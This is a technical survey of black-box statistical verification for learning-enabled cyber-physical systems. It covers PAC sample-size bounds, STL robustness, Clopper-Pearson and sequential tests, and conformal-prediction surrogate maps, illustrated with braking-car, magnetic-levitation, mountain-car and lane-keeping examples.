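# Verifying learning-enabled cyber-physical systems as black boxes with probabilistic guarantees

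## Treating a learned controller as a function from parameters to trajectories

A cyber-physical system (CPS) is a physical process controlled by software, such as a car, an aircraft or an insulin pump. It is learning-enabled if at least one component, such as a neural network that controls the brakes, was trained on data. Verifying such a system means establishing that it meets a stated requirement. White-box methods use the network's weights and the equations of the physical process. Black-box methods only run the system, nearly always in simulation, and observe its output. Their usual result is a small upper bound on the probability that a new run fails, derived from a given number of simulated runs. The ideas come from statistical model checking, a branch of computer science, and from randomised methods in control engineering.

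### The closed loop and executable access

For example, a neural network might control the brakes of a car approaching a stationary obstacle. The car on the road is the physical part of the system, which control engineers call the plant. Sensors measure the car's speed and the gap ahead. The network takes these two numbers as input and outputs a brake command. The car slows for a fraction of a second, the sensors measure again, and the cycle repeats until the car stops or hits something. This is a closed loop because the controller's output changes its next input. A small error at one step alters the inputs at every later step, so measuring the network's accuracy in isolation is not enough to tell whether the car will stop in time.

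Larger systems may have several neural networks in the control loop. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) lists perception, trajectory prediction, planning and low-level control among the tasks of learned components. It calls these components fragile, partly because conditions in use differ from those in training.

A verifier can often run the loop but cannot usefully look inside it. *Probabilistic Verification of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Conformal Regression* (Fan, Qin and Deshmukh, 2020) calls this "executable access". One reason is size. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) points out that analyzing the weights can prove properties of small networks, but networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large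 for it. The survey therefore counts systems that are too complex to reason about explicitly as black boxes, so even a manufacturer who owns all the code may have only a black box to verify. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes formal verification as much less developed than benchmark testing for networks that drive a car end to end, from sensor data to driving decisions.

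Verification is also harder when a system mixes different kinds of software or when different companies own its parts. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) notes that automated vehicles combine white-box and black-box AI components. It adds that bound propagation, a white-box technique that passes whole sets of inputs through a network, needs the trained weights and the architecture, so an assessor without them cannot use it. In shipping, different companies may supply the models of propulsion, navigation and collision avoidance. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) describes how suppliers compile these models into units with a standard interface, which hides the algorithm and protects their intellectual property. The units exchange inputs and outputs at fixed communication times, and their full internal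 state may be inaccessible.

### From parameters to a trajectory

The parameter vector θ holds the numbers that fix one simulation. For the braking car these could be the initial gap, the initial speed and the deceleration that the brakes achieve. The simulator turns θ into a trajectory, meaning the state of the system as a function of time, and a scoring rule turns the trajectory into one real number, the robustness ρ:

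θ → simulator → trajectory → ρ(θ)

From the outside, the network, the sensors and the physics together form a function that maps a short list of numbers to a single number.

Some uncertainties are signals rather than single numbers, such as the speed of a car in front or a gusting wind, but a finite vector can still encode them. *Statistical Verification using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (Qin, Xia and colleagues, 2024) uses a signal generator, a function that maps parameters to a signal. A signal made of k straight segments needs k + 1 numbers, one for the start of each segment and one for the end of the last. Five two-second segments would describe ten seconds of the front car's speed with six numbers. The 2026 ARCH competition for verification tools, whose falsification results appear in the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026), includes a format with piecewise constant signals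 and k equally spaced control points. With any such encoding, verification results cover only the signals it can represent. Two-second segments cannot represent a half-second tap on the brakes, for example, so no result about this θ covers it.

A simulator returns states at a finite list of times, and software interpolates between them. Fan and colleagues assume for simplicity that the interpolation is perfect, and they state that their formal guarantee is valid only for the interpolated trajectory. If two aircraft come too close and separate again between two sample times, the computed score may not reflect it.

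Both Qin and colleagues and Fan and colleagues also assume that one θ always gives the same trajectory. This fails when the simulator includes random sensor noise, because two runs from the same gap and speed can end differently, giving each starting condition a distribution of scores. Including the noise in θ restores the assumption, and the failure probability then covers both starting conditions and noise. *Learning practically stabilizing output-feedback nonlinear controllers* (2026) defines one random vector for each closed-loop experiment, containing all the random variables that determine its outcome, and evaluates 150,000 independent experiments. Requiring every θ to succeed becomes much stricter, since θ now includes every possible sequence of noise. If the noise is unbounded, any controller will probably fail under some sequence.

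### Signal temporal logic and robustness

A verifier needs an exact statement of the requirement. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for this purpose. Its formulas start from inequalities about the state, such as "gap > 0", and combine them with logical and temporal operators. Each operator has a rule for robustness, which Fan and colleagues and Qin and colleagues both take from the original definitions:

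| Formula | It holds when | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| f > 0 | the quantity f is positive | the value of f |
| ¬φ (not) | φ fails | minus the robustness of φ |
| φ ∧ ψ (and) | both hold | the smaller of the two |
| φ ∨ ψ (or) | at least one holds | the larger of the two |
| □[a,b] φ (always) | φ holds at every time from a to b | the minimum over that time |
| ◇[a,b] φ (eventually) | φ holds at some time from a to b | the maximum over that time |
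| φ U[a,b] ψ (until) | ψ holds at some time from a to b, and φ holds until then | for each candidate time, the smaller of ψ's value there and φ's lowest value up to then; the maximum of these |

A trajectory with positive robustness satisfies the formula, and one with negative robustness violates it. Fan and colleagues also count a robustness of exactly zero as satisfying the formula.

Suppose the car must keep a positive gap for ten seconds, written □[0,10](gap > 0). It starts 30 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s and brakes at a constant 8 m/s². The stopping distance is v²/(2a) = 400/16 = 25 m, and the car stops after 2.5 seconds. The smallest gap over the ten seconds is 5 m, so ρ = 5. At 22 m/s the stopping distance is 484/16 = 30.25 m, so ρ = −0.25 if the simulator lets the car roll through the obstacle. ρ is in metres and does not measure the severity of the crash, which here happens at 2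 m/s.

The score is harder to interpret when a formula combines several quantities. Corso and colleagues give the example of two aircraft that must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. By the rules above, the robustness at any instant is the larger of (horizontal distance − 500) and (vertical distance − 100). Aircraft 2,000 feet apart horizontally and 50 feet apart vertically score 1,500, and the vertical distance has no influence. Corso and colleagues warn that state variables of larger magnitude can dominate robustness in this way. This does not affect the sign of ρ. Rescaling the variables helps but requires knowing their ranges.

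### Every θ, or most θ

A verifier can check two properties of this function. The first is that every θ in a set Θ satisfies the requirement, meaning ρ(θ) ≥ 0 for all θ in Θ. The second is that a θ drawn from a probability distribution D over Θ satisfies the requirement with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the failure level.

The braking car shows that the "all θ" and "most θ" questions can have different answers. If the gap is fixed at 30 m, the deceleration is fixed at 8 m/s², and the initial speed ranges from 15 to 22 m/s, the car fails at speeds above √480, or about 21.91 m/s. The answer to the "all θ" question is therefore no. But if every speed in the range is equally likely, only 1.3% of runs fail, so the answer to the "most θ" question with ε = 5% is yes.

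A single failing run refutes a claim about all θ, but no finite number of passing runs can prove it if the verifier has only those observations. A function that dips below zero in a narrow gap between the tested points fits them as well as one that stays positive everywhere. Corso and colleagues note that proving the absence of failures may take infinitely many samples. Qin and colleagues add that the "all θ" problem is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm solves every instance.

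An extra assumption can close the gaps, most commonly a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast ρ can change with θ. In the braking example ρ = 30 − v²/16, which changes by at most 2.75 m for each m/s as long as v stays below 22. One run at 20 m/s with a margin of 5 m is therefore enough to verify every speed up to 5/2.75 ≈ 1.8 m/s higher. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes a method of this type for learned safety certificates, in which a check at one sampled state extends to a ball of states around it. But the 2.75 comes from the stopping-distance equation, which a verifier with only executable access does not have. The number of balls also grows quickly with the number of parameters in θ. With ten balls per axis, two parameters require 100 balls and ten parameters require ten billion.

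### The bound from runs without failures

The "most θ" question does have an answer from finitely many runs, and its derivation takes a few lines. Let p be the unknown probability that a run fails when θ comes from D. Draw N values of θ independently and simulate each. All N runs pass with probability (1 − p)^N. If p were larger than ε, this probability would be smaller than (1 − ε)^N. So a verifier who declares "p is at most ε" whenever all N runs pass will make a false declaration with probability at most

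β = (1 − ε)^N.

Here β is the confidence error and 1 − β is the confidence. A probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee states that, with probability at least 1 − β over the sample, the failure probability is at most ε. Solving for N gives N ≥ ln(1/β) / ln(1/(1 − ε)). *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (Alamo, Tempo and colleagues, 2013) quotes this sample size from earlier work.

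| Failure level ε | Runs for 95% confidence | Runs for β = one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 270 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,375 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 13,809 |
| one in a million | about 3.0 million | about 13.8 million |

The number of runs N grows only with the logarithm of 1/β, so higher confidence requires few extra runs. A low failure level ε requires many, since N is roughly 3/ε at 95% confidence. For ε = 10⁻⁶, that is three million runs, which take a single processor about 35 days at one second per simulation.

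The derivation uses only whether each run passed, so *SMC-ES* (2026), which applies the guarantee to synthesizing control policies, states it for any yes-or-no function of a random vector. The robustness values allow a somewhat stronger statement without more runs. By the theorem in Alamo and colleagues, the smallest margin among the N runs can replace zero as the threshold. If 59 runs all pass and the worst stops 1.2 m short of the obstacle, then with 95% confidence at most 5% of new runs stop closer than 1.2 m.

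The method also works when some sampled runs fail. If k of the N runs fail, *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* gives the condition that the sum of C(N,i) εⁱ(1 − ε)^(N−i), for i from 0 to k, be at most β. When k = 0, the sum reduces to (1 − ε)^N. For a 5% failure bound at 95% confidence, allowing one failure raises the number of runs needed from 59 to 93.

*A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (2026) explains that if the procedure were repeated many times, the bound would hold in at least a fraction 1 − β of the repetitions. β is easily misread as the probability that this particular controller is bad. A controller that fails in 10% of runs passes 59 in a row about once in 500 attempts. A team that tested only such controllers would rarely see a clean sample, but it would be misled every time it did.

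### Conditions of the guarantee

The draws must be independent of each other and of the controller. If a search algorithm chooses each θ to provoke a failure, the runs may be far more informative to an engineer, but (1 − ε)^N no longer applies to them. A developer also can't train the controller on the runs that will later validate it; *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* makes the independence of validation scenarios from the control law a formal condition. Retraining and retesting until a sample contains no failures makes it more likely that the controller passes by chance. Alamo and colleagues account for this by drawing a fresh sample at every attempt and slowly increasing the sample size. For ε = 5% at 95% confidence, one version of their rule requires 70 runs at the first attempt and 162 at the tenth, and the confidence covers all attempts together.

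The choice of D matters at least as much. In the braking example, 1.3% of runs fail if the speed is uniform between 15 and 22 m/s, but 9.1% fail if it is uniform between 21 and 22 m/s, even though the car, the controller and the dangerous speeds are the same. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which recommends statistical verification for large opaque models, names this dependence on the sampling as its main drawback. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification* (2026) also stresses that the conclusions depend strongly on whether the sampled operating conditions are representative. More runs cannot correct a wrong D, because they are all sampled from it.

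The bound also applies to the simulator, and it carries over to the real car only as far as the simulator is faithful. It covers only runs of a fixed length, so a bound from ten-second simulations does not cover the eleventh second. *PAC Model Checking of Black-Box Continuous-Time Dynamical Systems* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), for example, gives guarantees over finite time horizons. The level ε applies to each run, so a bound of one in a million per encounter still allows ten expected collisions in a fleet that has ten million encounters.

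The formula does not include the number of state variables or the size of the network, so 59 runs are enough for both a thermostat and a car with a billion-parameter network, although each run of the car takes longer to compute. By contrast, *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* puts the practical limit for methods that cover the state space with a grid at about six state variables on standard hardware. Its own example, a simplified car with five, uses a grid of about 159 million nodes. This larger computation approximates the largest set of states from which some controller could keep the car safe, whereas the 59 runs yield one number about one controller under one distribution.

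## A magnetic levitation controller tested by repeated simulation

A few numbers determined each simulation of the braking car, but some systems need only one. *Statistical Verification of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zarei, Wang and Pajic, 2020) tested a neural network that keeps a magnet floating above an electromagnet. The paper applied statistical model checking, which uses repeated simulated runs to estimate or bound the probability that a system meets its requirement.

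### The magnet and its requirement

The height y of the magnet follows the equation

ÿ = −g + k·i²/(M·y) − (c/M)·ẏ,

where g is gravity, M the mass of the magnet, i the current in the electromagnet, k the strength of the field and c the friction. The controller sets the current. It is of a type called NARMA-L2, short for nonlinear autoregressive moving average. From recent heights and currents, the network learns to predict the next height as one term that does not depend on the new current plus another term multiplied by it. The controller then solves this equation for the current that should bring the magnet to the desired height. The network in this example is small, with seven hidden layers of five neurons each, and it acts every 0.01 seconds.

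The only number in θ is the desired height, called the reference. Zarei and colleagues drew it from a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.7, restricted to between 0.5 and 4, and simulated each run for five seconds. Their requirement limits the integrated absolute error, which is the area between the reference and the actual height over time. This error never decreases during a run, so they only need to check it at the end. With a limit of 1.05, a run that ends with an error of 0.95 has a robustness of 0.10. They tried limits of 1.00, 1.05 and 1.10, and compared the pass probability with thresholds of 50%, 70% and 90%.

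### From acceptance sampling to black boxes

Ordinary model checking explores every state a system can reach, but the number of states often grows too fast for this to be practical. In 2002, Younes and Simmons proposed simulating random runs instead and using acceptance sampling to decide whether the system meets its specification. Acceptance sampling is a technique from industrial quality control in which an inspector judges a batch by testing some of its items.

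Sen, Viswanathan and Agha applied the idea to black-box probabilistic systems in 2004. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) explains that a black box in this sense can be sampled only from its initial state, whereas some other work assumes that the verifier can start a simulation from any state. The magnet fits the stricter setting. Each run starts from a freshly drawn reference and ends in a pass or fail.

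### Intervals from a fixed number of runs

If the runs are independent, the number of failures in N runs follows a binomial distribution. The Clopper-Pearson interval contains every failure probability p under which the observed count would not be surprisingly low or high. Its upper end is the p at which the observed number of failures or fewer would occur with probability β/2, and its lower end is the p at which that number or more would occur with probability β/2.

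Take 100 runs without a failure and β = 5%. The upper end solves (1 − p)^100 = 0.025, which gives p = 3.6%, and the lower end is zero. A verifier who needs only an upper bound can spend all of β on that side and gets 3.0%, the zero-failure bound again. With two failures in 100 runs, the upper end solves

(1 − p)^100 + 100·p·(1 − p)^99 + 4950·p²·(1 − p)^98 = 0.025.

The three terms are the probabilities of zero, one and two failures. Solving the equation gives 7.0% for the upper end of the interval, and the corresponding equation for the lower end gives 0.24%. If only an upper bound is needed, it is 6.2%. Two failures roughly double the bound, although the observed failure rate is only 2%.

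Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler and looser answer. To estimate a probability to within ±h, it is enough to take

N ≥ ln(2/β) / (2h²)

runs, whatever the true probability is. For h = 5 percentage points at 95% confidence this is 738 runs, and for one percentage point it is 18,445. The formula is convenient for planning because it does not depend on the outcomes. But for two failures in 100 runs it only places the failure probability below 15.6%. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the Clopper-Pearson interval always lies inside the Hoeffding interval. *What Are the Odds?* (2024) proves that another interval used in verification is also a wider version of Clopper-Pearson.

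Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, review the methods that existing tools use and recommend Clopper-Pearson intervals. They call a method sound if its intervals contain the true value at least as often as the stated confidence level requires, whatever the true value is. Many tools use unsound methods because they rely on the normal approximation from introductory statistics. For example, if the true failure probability is 1%, then 37% of samples of 100 runs contain no failure, and for each of those samples the normal approximation gives an interval that contains only zero and so excludes the true value.

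### Stopping early

A fixed N can waste simulations. If the first ten runs all fail, there is little reason to simulate another ninety. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test lets the verifier stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The test compares two values of the failure probability, for instance an acceptable 1% and an unacceptable 5%, by dividing the probability of the observed runs under 5% by their probability under 1%. This ratio starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 0.05/0.01 = 5, and each pass multiplies it by 0.95/0.99 ≈ 0.96. The verifier rejects the system when the ratio reaches 20 and accepts it when the ratio falls to 1/20.

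With these numbers, 73 passes in a row are enough to accept, and each failure raises the number of passes required by about 39. Two failures within the first seven runs are enough to reject. A fixed-sample test with the same two error limits of 5% needs 181 runs and accepts up to four failures.

The test can stop early without losing its error guarantee. If the true failure probability is 1%, the expected value of the ratio stays at 1 however long the test runs, so the probability that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The same argument with the roles of 1% and 5% reversed bounds the probability of wrong acceptance. The test gives no guarantee about its answer if the true failure probability is in the indifference region between 1% and 5%.

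Zarei and colleagues wanted to avoid that region. Their algorithm draws runs in batches and computes a Clopper-Pearson error probability after each batch. It stops when this probability falls to the chosen β, and they state that its answer is then correct with probability at least 1 − β. Budde and colleagues warn that it is not sound to recompute a Clopper-Pearson interval after every run and stop once it is narrow enough. Zarei and colleagues' rule is based on significance instead of width, but it has a similar weakness because each additional check is another chance to stop on the wrong side of the threshold. If the threshold is 50% and the true pass probability is only just above it, the algorithm will answer wrongly nearly half the time.

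One sound alternative is to use part of β for a rough first estimate and then calculate how many more runs are needed. Another is to use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that hold at all sample sizes simultaneously.

### What the levitation runs found

Zarei and colleagues executed their algorithm 100 times for each combination of error limit and threshold. They took the majority answer as the result. At β = 1%, the answers and the average numbers of runs were as follows:

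| Error limit | Threshold 50% | Threshold 70% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | True, 16 runs | True, 6.6 runs | True, 3.6 runs |
| 1.05 | True, 36 runs | True, 9.7 runs | True, 4.6 runs |
| 1.10 | False, 330 runs | True, 56 runs | True, 8.9 runs |

The slowest entry took 55 seconds on a desktop computer. The algorithm needs the most runs when the pass probability is close to the threshold, as it seems to be for a limit of 1.10 and a threshold of 50%. For that entry, eight of the 100 executions at β = 5% disagreed with the majority. This is more than the guaranteed maximum of 5%, but a method with an error rate of exactly 5% would still produce eight or more errors in 100 executions about 13% of the time.

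The meaning of "True" in the table is not obvious. The requirement is written as "the pass probability is greater than the threshold", and the paper's summary uses that meaning when it reports that the error stays below 1.05 with probability 0.5, but not below 1.10 with the same probability. These two results cannot both hold, because every run with an error below 1.05 also has an error below 1.10.

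The algorithm itself tests the opposite statement, that the pass probability is *less* than the threshold. The table is consistent under this reading, with a pass probability below 50% for limits of 1.00 and 1.05, and between 50% and 70% for a limit of 1.10. The run counts also support it. Showing at β = 1% that a pass probability exceeds 90% takes at least 44 runs, even if all of them pass, but the table reports an average of 3.6. Two or three failures can be enough to show that it is below 90%.

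The labels are still in some doubt, because the same paper's table for a walking robot is inconsistent under both readings unless its threshold column lists failure probabilities instead of pass probabilities.

### A disagreement about the same controller

Fan and colleagues tested the levitation example in the same year with a different method, conformal regression, drawing the reference uniformly from 0.5 to 4. They found the controller safe only for references between 0.5 and 1.4. Between 1.4 and 2.7, their predicted interval for the robustness was entirely below zero, so at least 95% of uniform draws there should fail. They read Zarei and colleagues as showing that the requirement holds with high probability, and suggested that statistical model checking could miss violations.

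The difference between the two distributions cannot explain a pass probability above 50%. About 65% of the normal distribution lies between 1.4 and 2.7, so references outside this region contribute about 35% even if they all pass. Inside it, at most 5% of the uniform draws may pass, which corresponds to a total length of 0.065. Even at the peak of the normal curve, that length adds only 4%. The pass probability under the normal distribution is therefore at most about 39%. Bad luck in sampling is also an unlikely explanation, since all 100 executions gave the same answer for a limit of 1.00.

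Other possible explanations are that the two teams simulated differently trained networks, that they used different limits on the error, or that one of the analyses contains a mistake. The choice of limit matters a great deal, because the pass probability crosses 50% at a limit somewhere between 1.05 and 1.10.

The explanation best supported by the sources is a confusion over the word "True". If it means "below the threshold", both teams found that the controller usually fails at the tighter limits, and their figures are also consistent. The safe region from 0.5 to 1.4 holds about 18% of the restricted normal distribution. With a pass probability of 18%, the algorithm of Zarei and colleagues would need about 2.5 runs on average for the 90% threshold at β = 5%, if it draws one run at a time. They report 2.5 for a limit of 1.00. For a limit of 1.10, however, their pass probability is above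 50%, which conflicts with the ceiling of 39%. The reports therefore agree only if Fan and colleagues used one of the tighter limits and a comparable network.

On this reading, the example is not evidence that statistical model checking misses violations. A method that samples from the whole distribution is unlikely to miss failures that make up most of it. It can miss a failing region whose probability is well below ε, as any finite sample can. It also returns one probability for the whole distribution and does not show which references fail, whereas the method of Fan and colleagues produces a map. Qin and colleagues develop that method further in a 2024 journal article and acknowledge that statistical model checking may need fewer simulations to reach a guarantee. Their case studies do not include the levitation controller.

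### Many requirements on one sample

Engineers usually have several requirements. A magnet should reach its reference quickly, and it should not overshoot or oscillate. Checking all of these on the same runs would be convenient, but a confidence of 95% applies to each requirement separately. With twenty requirements, the probability that at least one of the bounds is false could be as high as 20 × 5% = 100%.

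The union bound fixes this. The probability that at least one of m statements is false is at most the sum of their individual error probabilities, so the verifier tests each requirement at β/m. Because N grows only with the logarithm of 1/β, this adds relatively few runs when no run fails. For a failure level of 5% and an overall confidence of 95%, one requirement takes 59 runs, twenty take 117 and a thousand take 194. But the verifier must fix the list before looking at the data, and the bound is useless for an infinite list, such as every possible limit on the error.

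The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality solves this problem for limits on a single quantity. It bounds the largest gap between the observed and true distributions, and it requires the same number of runs as Hoeffding's inequality does for one limit. With 738 levitation runs, a verifier could estimate the pass probability for every error limit to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence that all the estimates are that accurate.

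Wang, Zarei and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems*, built a related test for comparing two systems. It applies to STL formulas with adjustable parameters, provided that changing a parameter in one direction can only make the formula easier to satisfy. They used it to check whether lane-keeping neural networks for a car settle as quickly as a conventional controller that optimises its actions with an explicit model. Large enough networks matched the conventional controller within a tolerance for every time limit, but a small one could fail to.

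*Probabilistic Verification of Black-Box Systems* (Blohm, 2025), a thesis at TU Wien, covers much more general classes of specifications. The required number of runs depends on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d of the class, which measures its flexibility. It is the size of the largest set of trajectories where, for every subset, some specification in the class accepts exactly that subset. The class of single upper limits on the error has d = 1. Given two runs with errors of 0.9 and 1.2, a limit can accept both, neither, or only the first, but not only the second. A class that sets separate upper limits on k quantities has d = k.

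Blohm's theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − β over the sample, every specification in the class that no sampled run violates has a failure probability below ε. The number of runs N must satisfy

N ≥ (2 / (ε·ln 2)) · [ln(1/β) + d·ln(2N) − ln(1 − e^(−Nε/8))].

N appears on both sides, so a computer has to search for the smallest value that works. For ε = β = 5%, that value is about 580 runs for d = 1, about 1,570 for d = 3 and about 5,550 for d = 10.

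The larger sample lets the verifier choose the specification after seeing the data. An algorithm can search the recorded runs for the tightest limits that every run satisfies, and the guarantee still holds for those limits as long as the class of specifications was fixed in advance. Blohm derives bounds on d for STL formulas with adjustable parameters, assuming the system's signals are sufficiently well behaved.

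The theorem gives no information about a specification that even one sampled run violates. To estimate the failure probabilities of all specifications in a class, including those with failures, the number of runs must grow roughly with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. The guarantee also covers each specification separately. If ten pass, each has a failure probability below ε, but the probability that a new run violates at least one of the ten may be close to 10ε. A verifier who needs all ten to hold together should include their conjunction in the class from the start, which may raise d and therefore the number of runs needed.

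## Mapping where a mountain-car controller succeeds, with conformal prediction

An engineer who knows that a controller fails in 11% of runs will usually also want to know which starting conditions lead to failure. The method that mapped safe and unsafe references for the levitation magnet was built to find these conditions. It fits a surrogate, a regression model that takes little compute, to the simulations. Conformal prediction then uses the surrogate's errors on held-out runs to calculate an interval for the robustness of new runs. A region of the parameter space counts as safe if the interval is entirely positive, unsafe if it is entirely negative, and unknown if it contains zero.

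*Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (Fan, Qin and colleagues, 2020) added a more selective way to divide the parameter space. Qin and colleagues published the journal version in 2024. Both versions compare ways of dividing the space on the mountain car, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, where a controller learns by trial and error from rewards. The car's engine is too weak to drive straight up a hill, so the controller must first roll the car back to gain speed.

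### From simulations to a label

For one region S of the parameter space, the method has seven steps:

1. Draw m values of θ independently from the distribution D, keeping only values inside S.
2. Simulate each θ and compute its robustness ρ(θ).
3. Split the runs at random into two halves. Fit the surrogate μ̂ to the first half, so that μ̂(θ) predicts ρ(θ). The second half is the calibration set, with n = m/2 runs.
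4. For each calibration run, compute the residual |ρ(θ) − μ̂(θ)|, and sort the residuals from smallest to largest.
5. Let d be the residual of rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
6. Find the surrogate's lowest and highest predictions over S, v_min and v_max.
7. Label S safe if v_min − d is above zero, unsafe if v_max + d is below zero, and unknown otherwise.

The method splits each unknown region into smaller ones and repeats the same steps on each, with fresh simulations, until the regions reach a minimum size. Qin and colleagues set ε to 5% and in most cases ran 100 simulations per region, which left 50 for calibration. Since 51 × 0.95 = 48.45, d is the 49th smallest of the 50 residuals, which is the second largest.

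The braking car, whose robustness was ρ = 30 − v²/16, shows why cutting a region helps. Suppose the speed v is again uniform between 15 and 22 m/s, the surrogate is a straight line, and there are enough runs to make sampling error negligible. The best line predicts 16.4 m at the lowest speed and 0.26 m at the highest, and 95% of the residuals are below 0.44 m. The interval for ρ extends from −0.18 to 16.9 m. Because it contains zero, the region is classified as unknown, although 98.7% of runs pass.

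The next step is to cut the range at 18.5 m/s. The lower half has an interval of 8.6 to 16.2 m and is safe. The upper half has an interval of −0.2 to 8.8 m and must be cut again. Cutting narrows the range of predictions and also makes the line fit the curve better, with d falling from 0.44 to 0.11 m.

### Why the held-out residuals give a bound

We want to prove that a new run, drawn from the same distribution, has a residual of at most d with probability at least 1 − ε. The proof requires only that the residuals be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable. The surrogate comes from the other half of the data, so it is a fixed function for the calibration runs. The n calibration residuals and the new run's residual are therefore exchangeable.

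Sort all n + 1 residuals together and suppose there are no ties. By symmetry, the new residual is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1, so its rank is at most k with probability k/(n + 1). If its rank is at most k, fewer than k calibration residuals are smaller, and the new residual is no larger than the kth smallest of them. If its rank is above k, at least k calibration residuals are smaller, and the new one exceeds the kth smallest. With d as the kth smallest calibration residual, this gives

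P(new residual ≤ d) = k/(n + 1).

Choosing k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ makes the right-hand side at least 1 − ε, and ties can only raise the probability. For n = 50 and k = 49, the right-hand side is 49/51, or 96.1%. Lindemann and colleagues add that if the residuals have a continuous distribution, the probability exceeds 1 − ε by at most 1/(n + 1), so the interval is not much wider than necessary.

This extends from single predictions to a region S. Every prediction in S lies between v_min and v_max, so whenever the new residual is at most d, the new robustness lies between v_min − d and v_max + d.

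The argument does not require an accurate surrogate. A poor surrogate produces large residuals and a large d, which usually results in an unknown region. The statement still applies to most θ, not all. For example, if the braking car's initial speed ranges from 15 to 20 m/s, the straight-line surrogate gives a lower limit of 5.04 m, but a car that starts at exactly 20 m/s stops 5.00 m from the obstacle.

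### Bounding the surrogate's extremes

The argument fails if v_min is higher than the surrogate's true minimum. An optimiser that works by trying points in the region returns the surrogate's value at one of them, so its reported minimum can be too high but never too low. An overestimate makes the region look safer than it is. If the surrogate drops below the reported v_min on a part of S with probability q, the bound on the failure probability grows from ε to ε + q.

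The remedy is to use a guaranteed lower bound as v_min and a guaranteed upper bound as v_max. Qin and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds, with a wider interval. They list global optimisation solvers, SMT solvers and range analysis for neural networks as ways to get such bounds. Some of these are white-box techniques, but a verifier can use them even when the real system is closed, because they are applied to the surrogate, a small function the verifier built.

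Finding the surrogate's extremes can take most of the running time. In an early mountain-car experiment, Fan and colleagues used a neural network with two hidden layers of ten neurons as the surrogate. Finding its extremes took 1,860 of the 3,541 seconds, while fitting it took one second.

The journal version mostly avoids the problem. It uses a Gaussian process, a regression model that returns a prediction and a standard deviation for every θ. A function called the kernel determines how the prediction bends between data points. Qin and colleagues chose a dot-product kernel plus a noise term, which makes the predicted surface a tilted plane. The extremes of a plane over a rectangle are at the rectangle's corners, so four evaluations find them exactly. But a plane fits a curved robustness function only over small regions, which helps to explain why the maps contain so many regions.

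### The mountain car

The car's position x and velocity v follow

ẋ = v, v̇ = −m·g·cos(3x) + (F/m)·u − c·v,

where u is the controller's command and m = 0.2, g = 9.8, F = 0.2 and c = 0.5. The slope term can reach 1.96. The engine term reaches only 1 if commands range from −1 to 1, so on the steepest part of the hill the engine loses.

The parameter vector θ holds the initial position, between −0.7 and 0.2, and the initial velocity, between −0.5 and 0.5. The requirement, ◇[0,10](x > 0.45), is that the car must pass position 0.45 at some time in the first ten seconds. The robustness is the highest position the car reaches in that time, minus 0.45.

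Qin and colleagues compared two ways to cut an unknown region. The naive way picks one parameter at random and halves the region along it. The other finds the θ where the Gaussian process has the largest standard deviation and cuts along every axis through that point. With two parameters this gives four rectangles, and with five it gives 32 boxes.

| Way of cutting | Regions explored | Safe volume | Unsafe volume | Unknown volume |
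|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random axis, equal halves | 457 | 89.01% | 10.99% | 0.00% |
| Through the point of greatest uncertainty | 364 | 88.72% | 11.28% | 0.00% |

The two maps agree closely, and the second needed 20% fewer regions. But using a Gaussian process does not guarantee fewer regions. Fan and colleagues also tried a third way of cutting, which explored 481 regions.

Of the two maps, the one that needed fewer simulations used 36,400, at 100 per region. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 simulations are enough to estimate the overall pass rate to within five percentage points. The map takes about 50 times as many, but it also shows where in the rectangle the failures are.

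The zero in the last column is surprising because the border between success and failure has to run through some of the regions, and one would expect at least the smallest of these to stay unknown. The zero probably arises because Fan and colleagues also call a region unsafe if any simulated run in it fails, even when its interval contains zero. The unsafe regions therefore include both those where nearly all runs fail and those that the verifier stopped dividing after one failure. Calling the latter unsafe is cautious, but it makes the 11% unsafe volume a poor estimate of the failure probability.

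### Lane keeping

The lane-keeping controller is a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the future reward of each action so the controller can take the best one. Its inputs are the car's sideways deviation from the centre of the lane, the angle between the car and the lane, and the derivatives and integrals of both. θ contains the initial deviation, from −0.3 to 0.3, and the initial angle, from −0.2 to 0.2.

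Qin and colleagues checked two requirements for the same controller over the same rectangle of starting conditions. The first requires the angle to stay between −0.4 and 0.4 for 15 seconds, and the method labelled the entire rectangle safe. The second requires the system to settle, with the deviation staying below 0.025 in absolute value from two seconds onwards. The method labelled 77.2% of the rectangle safe for this requirement, 22.0% unsafe and 0.8% unknown.

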